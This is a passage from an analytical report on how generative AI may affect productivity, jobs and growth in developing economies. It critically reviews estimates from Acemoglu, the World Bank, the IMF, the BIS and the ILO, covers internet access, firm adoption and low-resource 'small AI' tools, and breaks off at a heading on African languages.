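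Low wages create a further problem for Acemoglu's 23%, because a tool that saves enough labour to justify its price in the United States may not do so where labour is much cheaper. A ChatGPT Plus subscription at $20 a month costs about 25% of average income in low-income countries and 10% in lower-middle-income ones, according to Chaar and colleagues. Someone on the average income in a low-income country would have to produce at least a quarter more to cover the subscription. Free and cheaper models reduce this problem, and office workers in the capital earn well above the average. Even so, an economist who applies the American 23% to a poor country is assuming that AI is worth buying for the same share of exposed work there.

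### An illustration for a farming economy

The following calculation shows how these differences combine in an imaginary low-income country. All the numbers are assumptions. Agriculture is a third as exposed as services, in line with the OECD paper, and the saving is 15% of costs everywhere, close to Acemoglu's figure.

| Sector | Share of GDP | Exposed part of its work | Part of exposed work done with AI | TFP gain over ten years |
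| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agriculture | 35% | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Industry | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0.03% |
| Services | 45% | 15% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Whole economy | 100% | 10.5% | 12% | 0.2% |

The total is less than a third of Acemoglu's estimate for the United States, and services provide over three-quarters of it. If people used AI for 60% of the exposed work in every sector, the gain would rise to about 0.9%, which is still less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

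The estimate is much higher if AI improves crop yields. Suppose half of the country's farming, by value, followed advice from a phone service that raised productivity on that half by 5%. Hulten's formula gives a gain of 35% × 50% × 5%, or about 0.9%, which is more than four times the total in the table. Exposure scores would miss nearly all of this gain because they measure whether AI can do or speed up a farmer's existing tasks, and planting a better variety takes as long as planting a poor one. The very low estimates for farming economies therefore result from how economists measure exposure, not from Hulten's theorem. Only field trials can establish whether advice services raise yields by anything like 5% across half of a country's farming.

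### The World Bank's extension to 52 countries

The World Bank applied Acemoglu's approach to 52 countries and found that the expected gains in advanced economies were more than double those in emerging market and developing economies. It also rescaled five other estimates, including those of Aghion and Bunel and of Filippucci and colleagues, to reflect each group's exposure to AI and adoption of it. The range of results was narrower for developing economies because multiplying high and low estimates by the same small number brings them closer together, so the narrower range does not mean that economists know more about those economies.

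In *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reached a similar ranking with a different method. They used differences between 16 industries in 56 economies and concluded that generative AI was likely to benefit advanced economies more in the short run. Their result also depends on how exposed each industry is and how prepared each country is, so it is only partly independent of the World Bank's.

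The World Bank's finding depends heavily on holding adoption at current rates. In the bank's baseline projection, which assumes AI spreads as the internet did, AI use in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold in a decade. Because the formula multiplies by adoption, the gain would also grow about tenfold if new users saved as much as current ones. Rich countries would also use AI more, and the gap in adoption would widen from 24 percentage points to 46. The 52-country result is therefore a reasonable guide to which countries are ahead today, but it probably understates what developing countries could gain by the mid-2030s.

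The bank also assumed that adoption is even across industries, although its survey found that adoption is highest in information technology and professional services. This could bias the estimate in either direction. Those industries have the most exposed work, so an average rate understates how much exposed work people do with AI. But they are small in poor countries, where much of the economy may hardly change.

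### What the formula leaves out

Some omissions make the estimates too low. Acemoglu counted savings on existing tasks but left out new tasks and products, which accounted for much of the benefit of earlier technologies. The World Bank's example is computing, which led to smartphones and then to banking by phone. Acemoglu also left out faster science because he thought large advances were unlikely to affect the economy within ten years. That assumption was more natural in 2024 than it is now. A poor country could benefit from a new malaria drug or a drought-resistant seed even if hardly anyone there used AI.

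Movement of workers between firms may matter more in poor countries than in the United States. The theorem assumes that competition has already put workers where they are most productive, so it treats such movement as unimportant. In many poor countries, however, badly run firms survive for decades and well-run ones can't get loans. If AI helped the well-run firms grow and hire workers from the others, output would rise by more than the task savings. Output could also rise by less, since AI may instead help firms that are large because of their political connections. Studies cited by the World Bank found that AI in China raised productivity most in large firms and in those that were already productive. This is consistent with AI helping better firms grow, but it is not evidence that workers moved to them.

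Other omissions make the estimates too high. Experiments usually give people the tool for free and often train them, whereas a firm has to pay for subscriptions, training and changes to how it works. Chaar and colleagues note that these fixed costs are a heavier burden for small firms and those that can't easily borrow, which describes most firms in poor countries. The formula also compares the economy before AI with the economy after it has been adopted, and leaves out the years between, when productivity can fall while people reorganise their work. The estimates also omit the harm from errors. A wrong dose or a wrong tax return can cancel out the savings from many correct ones, and a clinic without a doctor is less able to catch the mistake.

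Higher GDP does not always make people better off. Acemoglu counts manipulative advertising, addictive social media and AI-powered cyberattacks among the new activities that AI makes possible. In one rough calculation, based on a study of what people would pay to be rid of social media, AI raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. These figures are very speculative, but the point applies to any country that measures its progress by GDP.

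Which of these biases is larger probably depends on the period. Over about five years, the costs of adoption probably matter more than new products, because firms pay them at the start and new products take time to spread. Over twenty years, new products and scientific advances could easily outweigh everything in the formula. Businesses in developing countries are also unsure. Formal firms in the World Bank's six-country survey expected AI to raise their output within three years by 2% if it develops slowly and by 21% if it develops fast. American firms gave a range of 3% to 8%.

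### From productivity to growth scenarios

The World Bank's growth scenarios use productivity estimates like these to project potential growth for the 2020s. In these scenarios, AI adds between 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points a year in advanced economies but at most 0.8 in developing ones. Even in the best case, potential growth in developing economies would be a full percentage point below its 2000s average of 5.9%.

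The World Bank chapter credits these ranges to Kose and Stamm, but their article reports results for the world as a whole and applies the same productivity boost to every group of countries. In its three scenarios, AI adds 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, adds 1 point, or raises it from 0.8% to about 2.7%, matching the best ten-year run on record. Kose and Stamm call the scenarios illustrative upper bounds and the equal boost "especially optimistic" for developing economies. With an equal boost, advanced economies could not gain 2.4 points while developing ones gain 0.8, so the chapter's ranges must include a further adjustment, probably for exposure and adoption.

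The timing is also odd. In Kose and Stamm's scenarios, the boost begins in 2026. If the boost in the chapter's ranges also began then, advanced economies would need 6 extra percentage points of growth every year from 2026 to 2029 to raise the decade's average by 2.4 points. The ranges make more sense as the effect of AI at full strength than as forecasts for this decade.

The 2.4 points are also more than twice the highest American task-based estimate, about 1 point. A gain that large would require AI to speed up invention as well as save time on existing work. The 0.8 points for developing economies are more than ten times what Acemoglu's method gives for the United States. A finance ministry that wants a cautious planning figure would do better with a forthcoming OECD study by Filippucci and colleagues, cited by Chaar and colleagues. It covers OECD and G20 countries and puts the gain at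 0.05 to 0.3 points a year over the next decade where skills, infrastructure and other complements are scarcest. These are even scarcer in most low-income countries than in the poorest G20 members.

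## The IMF's projections and the first measurements across countries

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to score each country on the scarcity of complements and to use those scores in a projection for the world economy. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, concluded that AI would widen the income gap between rich and poor countries even if everyone had equal access to it. Economists have since looked for the same pattern in industry and firm data, but that evidence is much thinner than the projections suggest.

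### From three inputs to a productivity gain

The first input is exposure, which the IMF measures as the share of workers in occupations that score above the median for overlap between what AI can do and what the job requires. That share is about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries.

The second is preparedness. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index gives 174 countries a score between 0 and 1. It has four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from official statistics and surveys of people's perceptions. Singapore scores 0.80, the United States 0.77, Malaysia 0.63, South Africa 0.50, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34.

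Access, the third input, stands for chips, data and computing power. It equals 1 if a country can get them freely and 0.5 if export controls or other barriers get in the way. The formula multiplies the three:

TFP gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark country's preparedness × exposure) × access

The benchmark comes from earlier IMF simulations for the United Kingdom, in which AI raised TFP by 1.3% to 3.4% over ten years. Scaled to the United States, the gain is 1.5% in a low case and 4.3% in a high case. The low case is about double Acemoglu's estimate.

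The low-income group's preparedness score is 0.35, or 45% of the American score. With sectors weighted by their share of output, the group's exposure is about 59% of the American level. Multiplying these two percentages gives 27%, so when American productivity rises by 4.3%, productivity in the low-income group rises by about 1.2%.

The IMF's calculation is weakest where it multiplies by preparedness. The preparedness index is an average of rescaled indicators, and nobody had measured whether a country with half the score gets half the gain. It might get a tenth of the gain, or nearly all of it. The lower gains for poorer countries therefore follow from how the formula uses the index and exposure, and the calculation isn't independent evidence that those countries will gain less.

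### What the global model does with the gains

Cerutti and colleagues put these gains into the IMF's model of the world economy, in which households decide how much to work and save, firms invest, regions trade and central banks set interest rates. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms buy more equipment and output rises more than productivity does. In the high case, world TFP is 2.4% higher after ten years and world GDP is nearly 4% higher.

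| Group | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

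According to the paper's abstract, the gain in advanced economies is potentially more than double that in low-income countries. In the table, the United States gains twice as much as the low-income group and Europe about 1.6 times as much. The ratio exceeds two only in comparison with the rest of the world.

The label "low-income" is also misleading. The group consists of Bangladesh, Cambodia, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Laos, Myanmar, Nigeria and Senegal, all of which the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income. Countries such as Niger and Malawi are in the "rest of the world" group, for which the model uses the exposure and preparedness values of the other eight.

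In the first of two further scenarios, restrictions on chips and data halve the productivity gain in every poorer region except China. Output in those regions is about 1 percentage point lower than in the high case, and the American gain becomes more than three times that of the low-income group. Halving the productivity gain therefore removes less than half of the group's 2.7% output gain in the high case, which suggests that some of that gain comes through trade with countries where AI has raised output.

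The other scenario raises each group's preparedness to the level of its best country, which is Malaysia for emerging Asia and Chile for the other emerging markets. For low-income countries the score rises from 0.38 to 0.48, although in the rest of the paper the group's average is 0.35 and its best member, Senegal, scores 0.40. The gap with rich countries narrows but does not close, because in the formula better networks and schools raise preparedness but leave exposure unchanged. Even with the American preparedness score, the low-income group would get only about 59% of the American productivity gain. Over several decades this is probably too pessimistic, because better schools and electricity also move people out of farming and into jobs where AI is more useful.

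In the model, AI makes services such as health care and education cheaper to provide in rich countries, which lowers the value of their currencies against those of poorer countries. Poorer countries can then import more cheaply but find it harder to sell their exports.

The model leaves out unemployment, disruption while firms reorganise, and foreign ownership of firms, all of which matter in poor countries. Without foreign owners, profits in the model never leave the country. Cerutti and colleagues describe the results as scenarios, not definitive forecasts.

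### The 4% for sub-Saharan Africa

The IMF's best-known figure for Africa comes from *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), which uses the task-based method but replaces the preparedness score with an estimate of how many people actually use AI. It estimates that under current conditions, AI would raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% and GDP by 0.4% over ten years. With high adoption, the gains would be 2.1% and 4.0%.

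The productivity gain in the high case has four parts:

| Step | Added productivity over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Current conditions | 0.2 points |
| Adoption rises to levels seen in richer regions | 0.8 points |
| AI raises productivity in farming | 0.8 points |
| AI spreads to other work now counted as barely exposed | 0.3 points |

Estimated adoption in the region is below 10%. The estimate is rough because it starts from activity on Windows computers and adjusts for people who use phones. The farming part relies on gains found in trials of advice services, and those gains would have to hold across the region.

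Almost half of the 4% comes from extra investment, because Schindler and colleagues assume that capital grows in proportion to productivity. This roughly doubles the effect on GDP, while the same step in Acemoglu's estimate for the United States increases the effect by 40% to 75%. Someone has to finance that investment, but Schindler and colleagues write that investors avoid the region because of unreliable power, small markets and high perceived risk.

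ITWeb Africa's *IMF sees 4% AI growth boost for Africa* reported that AI would add 0.2% to GDP at current levels of use and 4% with stronger adoption. But 0.2% is the figure for productivity. The figure for GDP is 0.4%, so the gain with stronger adoption would be ten times as large, rather than twenty.

The IMF has two quite different estimates for similar countries. In its global model, the low-income group, which includes Nigeria, gains 0.9% to 2.7%, while in the African study the region gains 0.4% unless adoption accelerates. Current use is so low that the African estimate seems the better guide to the next few years. Over ten years it is probably too low, because it holds adoption near today's level and limits the saving per task to what older models achieved.

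### A regression on 56 economies

Gambacorta and colleagues, most of whom work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, used data on what industries actually produced. They compared how fast each of 16 industries grew in 56 economies between 2022 and 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

If AI raised growth, they reasoned, it should have done so most in exposed industries in well-prepared countries. Their equation is:

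growth of industry *j* in country *c* = β × (preparedness of *c* × exposure of *j*) + γ × (industry's share of the economy in 2022) + country effect + industry effect + error

The country effect accounts for anything that speeds up every industry in a country, such as a tax cut, and the industry effect accounts for anything that speeds up one industry everywhere. β then shows whether the growth gap between, say, finance and farming is wider in better-prepared countries.

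The gap in growth between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one was about 2 percentage points wider when preparedness was one standard deviation higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly 0.2 to 3.8 points. It hardly changed when Gambacorta and colleagues allowed for the number of industrial robots.

However, good institutions could produce the same result without any AI. Banks, universities and software companies need reliable courts, educated staff and competent regulators more than farms do, so they may grow faster than farms in well-run countries in any year. Well-run countries also score highly on the preparedness index, because it measures many of the same things. The country and industry effects do not remove an advantage that only some industries have in only some countries.

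Two details make this explanation more likely. All four parts of the index predict growth about equally well, and the statistically strongest is regulation and ethics, not digital infrastructure. The effect is also very large for a technology that most firms had barely begun to use. The paper doesn't report the simple check of running the same regression on years before 2022, where a similar β would rule out generative AI as the cause.

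Its country-level results are measured relative to Cambodia, the country with the smallest predicted effect. Growth rises by 0.6 percentage points more in advanced economies than in Cambodia, and by 0.4 points more in emerging ones. The method can't show how much, if anything, AI added to growth in Cambodia itself. The calculation also uses the same increase in preparedness for every country, so the 0.2-point difference between the two groups comes entirely from their mix of industries. The emerging group includes Singapore and Hong Kong, which are richer than most advanced economies and have large financial sectors.

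*Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026), a later summary for policymakers, puts the figure for emerging economies at 0.45 points and adds a long-run simulation of 70 countries. In the simulation, if AI raises American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade, GDP rises by over 2 percentage points more in advanced economies than in emerging and developing ones. The difference falls below 1 point if other countries close half of their preparedness gap with the United States. This result is more hopeful than the IMF's, but it also assumes that the preparedness index determines how much a country gains.

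### Gains in large and productive firms

The Chinese studies cited by the World Bank compare firms within one country, so differences between national institutions don't distort their results. In these studies, large and already productive firms gained most from AI. The closest comparison is the 4% average gain among European firms, which also describes whole businesses.

The pattern is often reversed among individual workers. In the studies of software development that Gambacorta and colleagues collected, junior developers gained 21% to 67% and senior ones 7% to 26%. The two findings are compatible because a new developer who gets an AI assistant already has a computer, a manager and colleagues who check the code, whereas a struggling firm may lack equivalent support, such as orderly records or someone with time to redesign the work.

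Part of the Chinese pattern may also reflect which firms adopt AI. Well-managed companies are more likely to adopt it and more likely to improve even without it, and company accounts alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of good management. Either way, averages from large Chinese or European firms are a poor guide to AI's effects in countries where most people work for themselves or in tiny businesses.

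A gain of 4% is also modest compared with what firms lose to other problems. In sub-Saharan Africa, 78% of firms report regular power cuts, with average losses of 8.4% of annual sales, according to Schindler and colleagues. For many of them, a steadier electricity supply would be worth more than an AI tool and would also make the tool more useful.

### Schooling and the slow escape from low productivity

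In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) asked a similar question about whole countries, namely which ones manage to catch up once technology is available. They divided countries into four groups by TFP relative to the United States and counted how often countries changed group over five-year periods between 1960 and 2015.

A country in the bottom group, with less than 65% of the American level, had an 11.4% chance of leaving that group within five years. At that rate, the average wait is about 44 years (5 ÷ 0.114). By the same method, the wait was about 16 years for capital and 32 years for human capital, which the study measures mainly through schooling. Countries found it easier to acquire machines and education than to use them productively.

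Countries with less schooling also took longer to leave the bottom productivity group. Those with below-median human capital took an average of 79 years, against 28 years for those above the median. When Imam and Temple estimated the dividing line from the data instead of using the median, the figures were 65 and 25 years.

The authors explicitly reject the conclusion that countries below a certain level of schooling can't catch up. They estimate the dividing line at 68% of the American level of human capital, with a margin of error from 40% to 84%, a range that covers much of the world. Some countries below the line did move up. Once the authors controlled for each country's exact starting productivity and income, human capital no longer clearly predicted which countries would leave the bottom group, though it still predicted faster productivity growth in general. Schooling is probably partly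 a marker for other strengths, such as good management and a capable state.

The data end in 2015, so they cover the spread of the internet but not today's AI. Wider access to digital technology did not noticeably speed up the escape from low productivity. The average wait in the bottom group was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years after, although the difference could be due to chance.

Imam and Temple illustrate two possible effects of AI. The average wait falls from 44 years to 29 if AI helps countries at every level to move up, but rises to 59 if it mainly helps those that already have strong skills and institutions. They chose the size of these effects, so the results don't show which outcome is more likely. A tool that cheaply replaces missing expertise could also weaken the link between schooling and catching up, and data from before 2015 couldn't show that.

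### What national productivity figures show so far

Nobody has yet detected a gain from AI in the national productivity figures of a low- or lower-middle-income country. The BIS regression is the nearest attempt, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of good institutions. Schindler and colleagues write that even in advanced economies, economy-wide productivity gains have "so far proved elusive".

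AI-related demand for semiconductors and computing equipment has contributed to a surge in exports from several emerging economies, according to Gambacorta and colleagues. But this is income from selling hardware to AI companies, mostly abroad, rather than a gain from using AI at home.

Average labour productivity in sub-Saharan Africa was about the same in 2024 as in 1991, according to an IMF study reported by Techpoint Digest. TFP added only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth over the past 25 years. A large gain from AI would stand out against this flat record, but the IMF estimates that AI would add only 0.04 percentage points a year to GDP growth under current conditions. The IMF's *Regional Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that the region's growth will slow from 4.5% in 2025 to 4.3% in 2026, as the war in the Middle East raises fuel and fertiliser prices. That 0.2-point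 slowdown is five times the estimated effect of AI, so the lack of a visible gain doesn't show that there is none.

The high-adoption scenario would be easier to confirm or rule out. It adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, nearly doubling the region's recent rate. A difference of that size should be visible over a decade if statisticians can separate it from the effects of better electricity, schooling and commodity prices.

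## The World Bank's count of jobs that could gain from AI

National accounts in poorer countries show no clear gain from AI yet. When the World Bank released the *World Development Report 2026* in August, however, it said AI could meaningfully boost productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7% in high-income countries. It put 4.5% of jobs in developing economies at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income ones. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that poorer countries could get nearly as much of the benefit as rich ones, with less than a third of the automation risk.

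The 16.2% is a share of jobs, not a gain in productivity. If people in those jobs currently produce as much as the average worker, and all of them became 10% more productive, output would rise by 1.6%. In the report, the World Bank calls these jobs "amenable to being complemented by AI", which means only that AI could help with them. The announcement goes further by using the word "meaningfully", which the scores behind the figure can't support because they include no estimate of how much more anyone would produce.

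### How a job comes to count

The scores come from an index that the ILO built with NASK, a Polish research institute. The researchers scored nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations on how feasible it would be for generative AI to automate them. They set the scores using a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and an AI model.

Each occupation then gets two numbers: the average score of its tasks and how widely those scores vary. If the average is high and the variation small, AI could do most of the work, as in many clerical jobs. If the average is low but the variation large, AI could do some tasks but a person would still have to do the rest. A shop assistant, for example, could use AI to keep track of stock but not to fill the shelves. The index uses these two numbers to sort exposed occupations into four gradients. It counts jobs in gradients 3 and 4 as at risk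 of automation and those in gradients 1 and 2 as jobs that AI could enhance.

Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend?*, applied the index to 135 countries. The ILO published the study, but two of its three authors work for the World Bank, and it was background research for the *World Development Report*, according to Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs*. A country's share of jobs that AI could enhance is a simple sum:

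share = Σ eₒ, over all occupations *o* in gradients 1 and 2

Here eₒ is the share of the country's workers in occupation *o*. A job counts in full whether AI could help with a few of its tasks or half of them.

This helps explain why the shares for rich and poor countries are so close. Every country has shop assistants and drivers, who fall in the lower gradients. Clerical and professional jobs are more common in rich countries and account for much of the upper gradients. The lower gradients also include office managers and psychologists, but in low-income countries the largest group of exposed workers is in wholesale and retail trade. The 16.2% and the 18.7% therefore cover rather different jobs, and AI can probably do less for a market trader than for an office manager.

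The split between automation and enhancement is inferred from the scores rather than from observing AI at work. Gmyrek and colleagues support it with American research, which found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose, but increased as exposure varied more between tasks. The pattern may be weaker where low wages mean an employer saves little by replacing a clerk.

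The shares also depend on how exposed a job must be before researchers count it. The IMF's above-median rule puts 60% of workers in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries in exposed jobs, while Gmyrek and colleagues' totals for similar groups are about 32% and 15%. The World Bank compared six sets of scores from three research teams and found correlations between 0.55 and 0.91. The indices therefore broadly agree on which jobs are more exposed than others, but that doesn't settle where the cutoff should be.

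Gmyrek and colleagues had surveys of individual workers for only 50 countries. For the others, they used less detailed employment tables and filled in the missing detail with data from a similar country, matched on its mix of occupations, internet use, region, income and population. China is missing, so the sample covers less than a third of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

### The same job title, different work

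The index is based on the assumption that a bookkeeper in Ghana does the same tasks as one in Poland. Gmyrek and colleagues tested this assumption with skills surveys from 46 countries. Within the same occupations, workers in poorer countries used computers less, did less analytical work and did more manual work. When the researchers recalculated exposure from the tasks people reported, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell far down the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They concluded that standard exposure scores probably overstate what AI could change in poorer countries.

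The direction of this correction is convincing, but its size is uncertain. The survey used in most of the poorer countries asked different questions, so the researchers had to estimate how analytical a job was from how much the worker used a computer. A low score therefore partly reflects a shortage of computers. The survey data also date from 2012 to 2016 and cover only urban areas. The correction applies to average scores and not to the four gradients, so there is no corrected figure to replace the 16.2%.

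Progress in AI, however, tends to raise the count. The index dates from 2025, and AI agents can now do longer and harder tasks than they could then. In the World Bank's scenarios for 2035, the share of jobs exposed to AI rises.

### Workers without internet

Workers can gain from AI only if they can access it. In 49 countries with suitable data, Gmyrek and colleagues found 441.8 million jobs that AI could enhance, but the people in 66.9 million of those jobs (15%) have no internet access. The 15% figure includes the United States and other rich countries where nearly everyone is online, and leaves out many of the poorest countries, so the share for low-income countries is much higher.

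Guinea-Bissau shows how much a country's exposure can shrink when only workers with internet access are counted. Shop assistants make up 5.1% of its workers and drivers of cars, taxis and vans another 1.4%, so these two occupations add 6.5 percentage points to the country's exposure. But only 4.3% of the shop assistants and 7.8% of the drivers have internet access, and those who do make up about 0.3% of the country's workers. In Poland the same two occupations account for 8.3% of workers, and nearly all of them are online.

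In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people in those jobs have internet access, so 1.2% of workers could use AI in an exposed job. Most of these workers seem to live in the richest fifth of households, where AI could enhance about a quarter of jobs. The West African surveys record internet access for the household, not for each worker. They date from 2021, so the current figures are probably higher.

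The estimated loss is larger when the test of access is stricter. The World Bank's earlier study, *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, found that gaps in digital access hold back up to half of the jobs in the region that AI could make more productive, or about 17 million. It measured whether people had basic digital technology at work, while the 15% is based on internet access in general. A shop assistant with internet at home but no computer at work would count as having access only under the broader measure.

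Internet access also depends on electricity and affordable devices, which many people in low-income countries lack. The World Bank reports that in 2024, 32% of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet. It also reports that 89% of ten-year-olds in the region could not read and understand a simple text, which limits how much a written chatbot can help them even with a reliable connection.

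Lack of internet access does little to protect workers whom AI might replace. In low-income countries, fewer than 3% of jobs are at high risk of automation, but most people who hold them are online. Among college graduates there, 13.2% have such jobs, and 72% of that group have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues call this combination "small buffer, big bottlenecks". They expect disruption to reach poorer countries faster than productivity gains, because clerks are already connected while many shopkeepers and drivers are not.

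Overall hiring shows little sign of this so far. The World Bank analysed online job postings in 84 economies from 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, postings for jobs that AI could easily replace fell clearly in high-income countries. In the other economies, the fall was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Online postings miss most informal work, but they are a reasonable place to look for losses among clerks and professionals. Employers who have the internet connection needed to replace clerks with AI will still do so only if they find it worthwhile.

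### Who uses AI

ChatGPT use is much lower in poorer countries. The World Bank found that in April 2025 nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used it, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Exposure would explain only about a threefold difference between the high-income and low-income groups, which leaves a further factor of roughly twelve to other causes.

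The comparison covers only internet users, so being offline can't be one of those causes. Slow or expensive data, shared phones, limited literacy, chatbots that work poorly in local languages and a lack of anything useful to ask could all contribute. Connecting more people to the internet would therefore close only part of the gap in use across whole populations.

The upper-middle-income figure is far too low because it largely misses China, where few people use ChatGPT. Elsewhere in the chapter, the bank assumes a rate of 53% for China, based on estimates of how many people there use other AI services. China has more than a billion internet users, so including them at that rate could bring the upper-middle-income figure close to the rich-country one. The omission of China doesn't affect the 0.7% for low-income countries, though that figure also leaves out people who use only other chatbots.

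If a fifth of the workers in the headline 16.2% were offline and 15% of the rest used AI at work, AI would be helping in roughly 2% of jobs. Both inputs are assumptions. The 15% is about three times the rate of ChatGPT use among internet users in lower-middle-income countries, but use has probably grown since April 2025.

The gap is much narrower among established businesses. The World Bank's survey covered about 3,800 formal firms in its six developing countries and 392 in the United States. In the six countries, 20% of firms used chatbots, compared with 34% in the United States. For AI agents or automated processes, which usually require a firm to change how it works, the shares were 10% and 24%.

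| Technology and size of firm | Six developing countries | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, 5–19 workers | 17% | 24% |
| Chatbot, 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |
| Agents or automated processes, 5–19 workers | 8% | 14% |
| Agents or automated processes, 20 or more workers | 14% | 42% |

AI use among small firms differs little across countries, mainly because small American firms don't use much AI either. It differs much more among larger firms, which are also the most likely to have the data and staff to reorganise around AI.

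National income does not predict well which of these firms use AI. Adoption in Kenya and Nigeria is similar to that in the United States, and higher than in Mexico and Thailand, which are considerably richer. Within countries, a firm's productivity also seems to matter little. The bank writes that a 1% rise in labour productivity is associated with a 1.2% rise in the likelihood of adopting AI, but its regression coefficient appears to imply an increase about a hundredth as large. If so, a firm twice as productive as another would be less than 1 percentage point more likely to use AI. Structured management practices and having recently introduced new products are much better predictors.

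Some firms use AI with very few of the resources that usually support it. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records have adopted AI in some form, mostly chatbots on mobile phones. About nine in ten firms across the six countries use messaging apps, although fewer than a third of their workers use a computer every day. Firms that had not adopted AI told the bank that the main reasons were lack of knowledge and high cost. For such firms, training may help more than better infrastructure. The survey leaves out the informal traders and farmers for whom a lack of electricity and devices is more likely to be the main obstacle.

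### What firms expect

Firms in the same survey estimated how much AI would change their output in three years if they kept the same number of workers. In their most likely scenario, firms in the six developing countries expected a rise of 11%, and American firms expected 7%. Few firms expected to cut jobs because of AI.

These are forecasts by managers, many of whom have not used the technology. The firms with less experience of AI expect more from it, which could mean that they have more room to improve or that they have not yet run into the difficulties. Their forecasts for slow and fast progress in AI also differ much more than the American ones do. The expected gain of 11% helps in judging whether firms are likely to try AI, but it is weak evidence of what they will gain. The gain measured among European firms was 4%.

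### Small AI

The World Bank proposes "small AI", its name for tools that work where power, connectivity and devices are scarce. People use these tools through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, and some need no connection.

One kind runs on the phone itself. Nuru, an app for farmers, diagnoses crop disease from a photograph of a leaf without internet access. A model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters. According to the World Bank, a model with up to 10 billion parameters needs 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory and can run on a phone or laptop. A model with more than 100 billion needs a data centre and constant internet access. The cheapest smartphones have only a few gigabytes of memory, so for now they suit narrow tools like Nuru better than a general chatbot. Small models are improving fast. In 2022 a model needed 540 billion parameters to match the first ChatGPT.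 By 2024, 3.8 billion were enough, and the price of output of that quality had fallen from about $20 to a few cents.

The other kind keeps a large model in a data centre and makes it easier to reach. With Ask Viamo Anything, people dial a local number on a basic phone, ask a question aloud and hear the answer, so they don't need internet access or the ability to read. Written chatbots can also work with little bandwidth, because an answer of a few hundred words takes up a few kilobytes, while a web page is often a thousand times larger. A teacher or trader with a slow or expensive connection may find a chatbot in a messaging app more practical than searching the web.

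The evidence that people keep using such services is encouraging but limited. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, new users of Ask Viamo Anything typically ask about one or two topics in a single exchange. After five to ten uses, they have about five exchanges on three to five topics. The bank interprets this as growing trust. But people who find the service useless stop calling, so the remaining users would look more engaged even if nobody's habits had changed.

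Accuracy figures need similar care. Cough Against TB, an Indian app that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, flagged nine in ten people who had the disease. A health ministry would also need to know what share of healthy people the app flagged to estimate how many unnecessary tests it would cause.

Small AI reduces the need for complements but doesn't remove it. Someone still has to charge the phone and pay for the call, and a tool that runs a large model in the cloud still depends on the company that provides the model. Smaller models can do less and fail more often in conditions unlike their training data. The World Bank also warns that companies may not build tools for people who can't pay for them, and argues that governments should help by opening their data, providing computing power and buying tools that work offline.

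Most of the people small AI tools are meant for are outside the 16.2%. The count leaves out nearly all farmers, because agriculture has almost no exposure in any income group. It also doesn't cover uses outside work, such as health advice sent to pregnant women by text message. The count is therefore a poor measure of what small AI could do.

### A century's progress in a decade

The case for small AI is also the main support for the World Bank's claim about a century's progress in a decade. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) repeated the claim and the bank's conditions about power, connectivity, skills and institutions, but its headline was about growth. At 2% growth a year, income rises about sevenfold in a century. Achieving the same rise in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, compared with 4.9% in the bank's most optimistic scenario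 for developing economies.

Where it makes the claim, the World Bank gives an argument and examples but no calculation. It argues that training enough doctors, farm advisers and officials can take generations, and that AI could make their expertise available much sooner. One of its examples is Kenya's judiciary, which uses an AI tool to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. The tool has helped reduce the backlog, but the number of cases assigned doesn't show how much sooner people got a settlement, or how many would have waited without the tool.

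The bank has better evidence that AI itself is arriving quickly. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But a technology can arrive in a country long before most people there can use it. Over a century after electricity reached the first lower-income countries, more than half of people in low-income countries still don't have it.

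## AI in African languages

An AI tool that works badly in a farmer's language is of little use to her, even if she has a charged phone and a good signal. Models generally do best in English and worst in languages with little text online, which include most African ones. On exam questions, the best models now do nearly as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. The gap remains wide for some smaller languages and for cheaper models, and there is less evidence about speech.

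### Why models do worse in some languages

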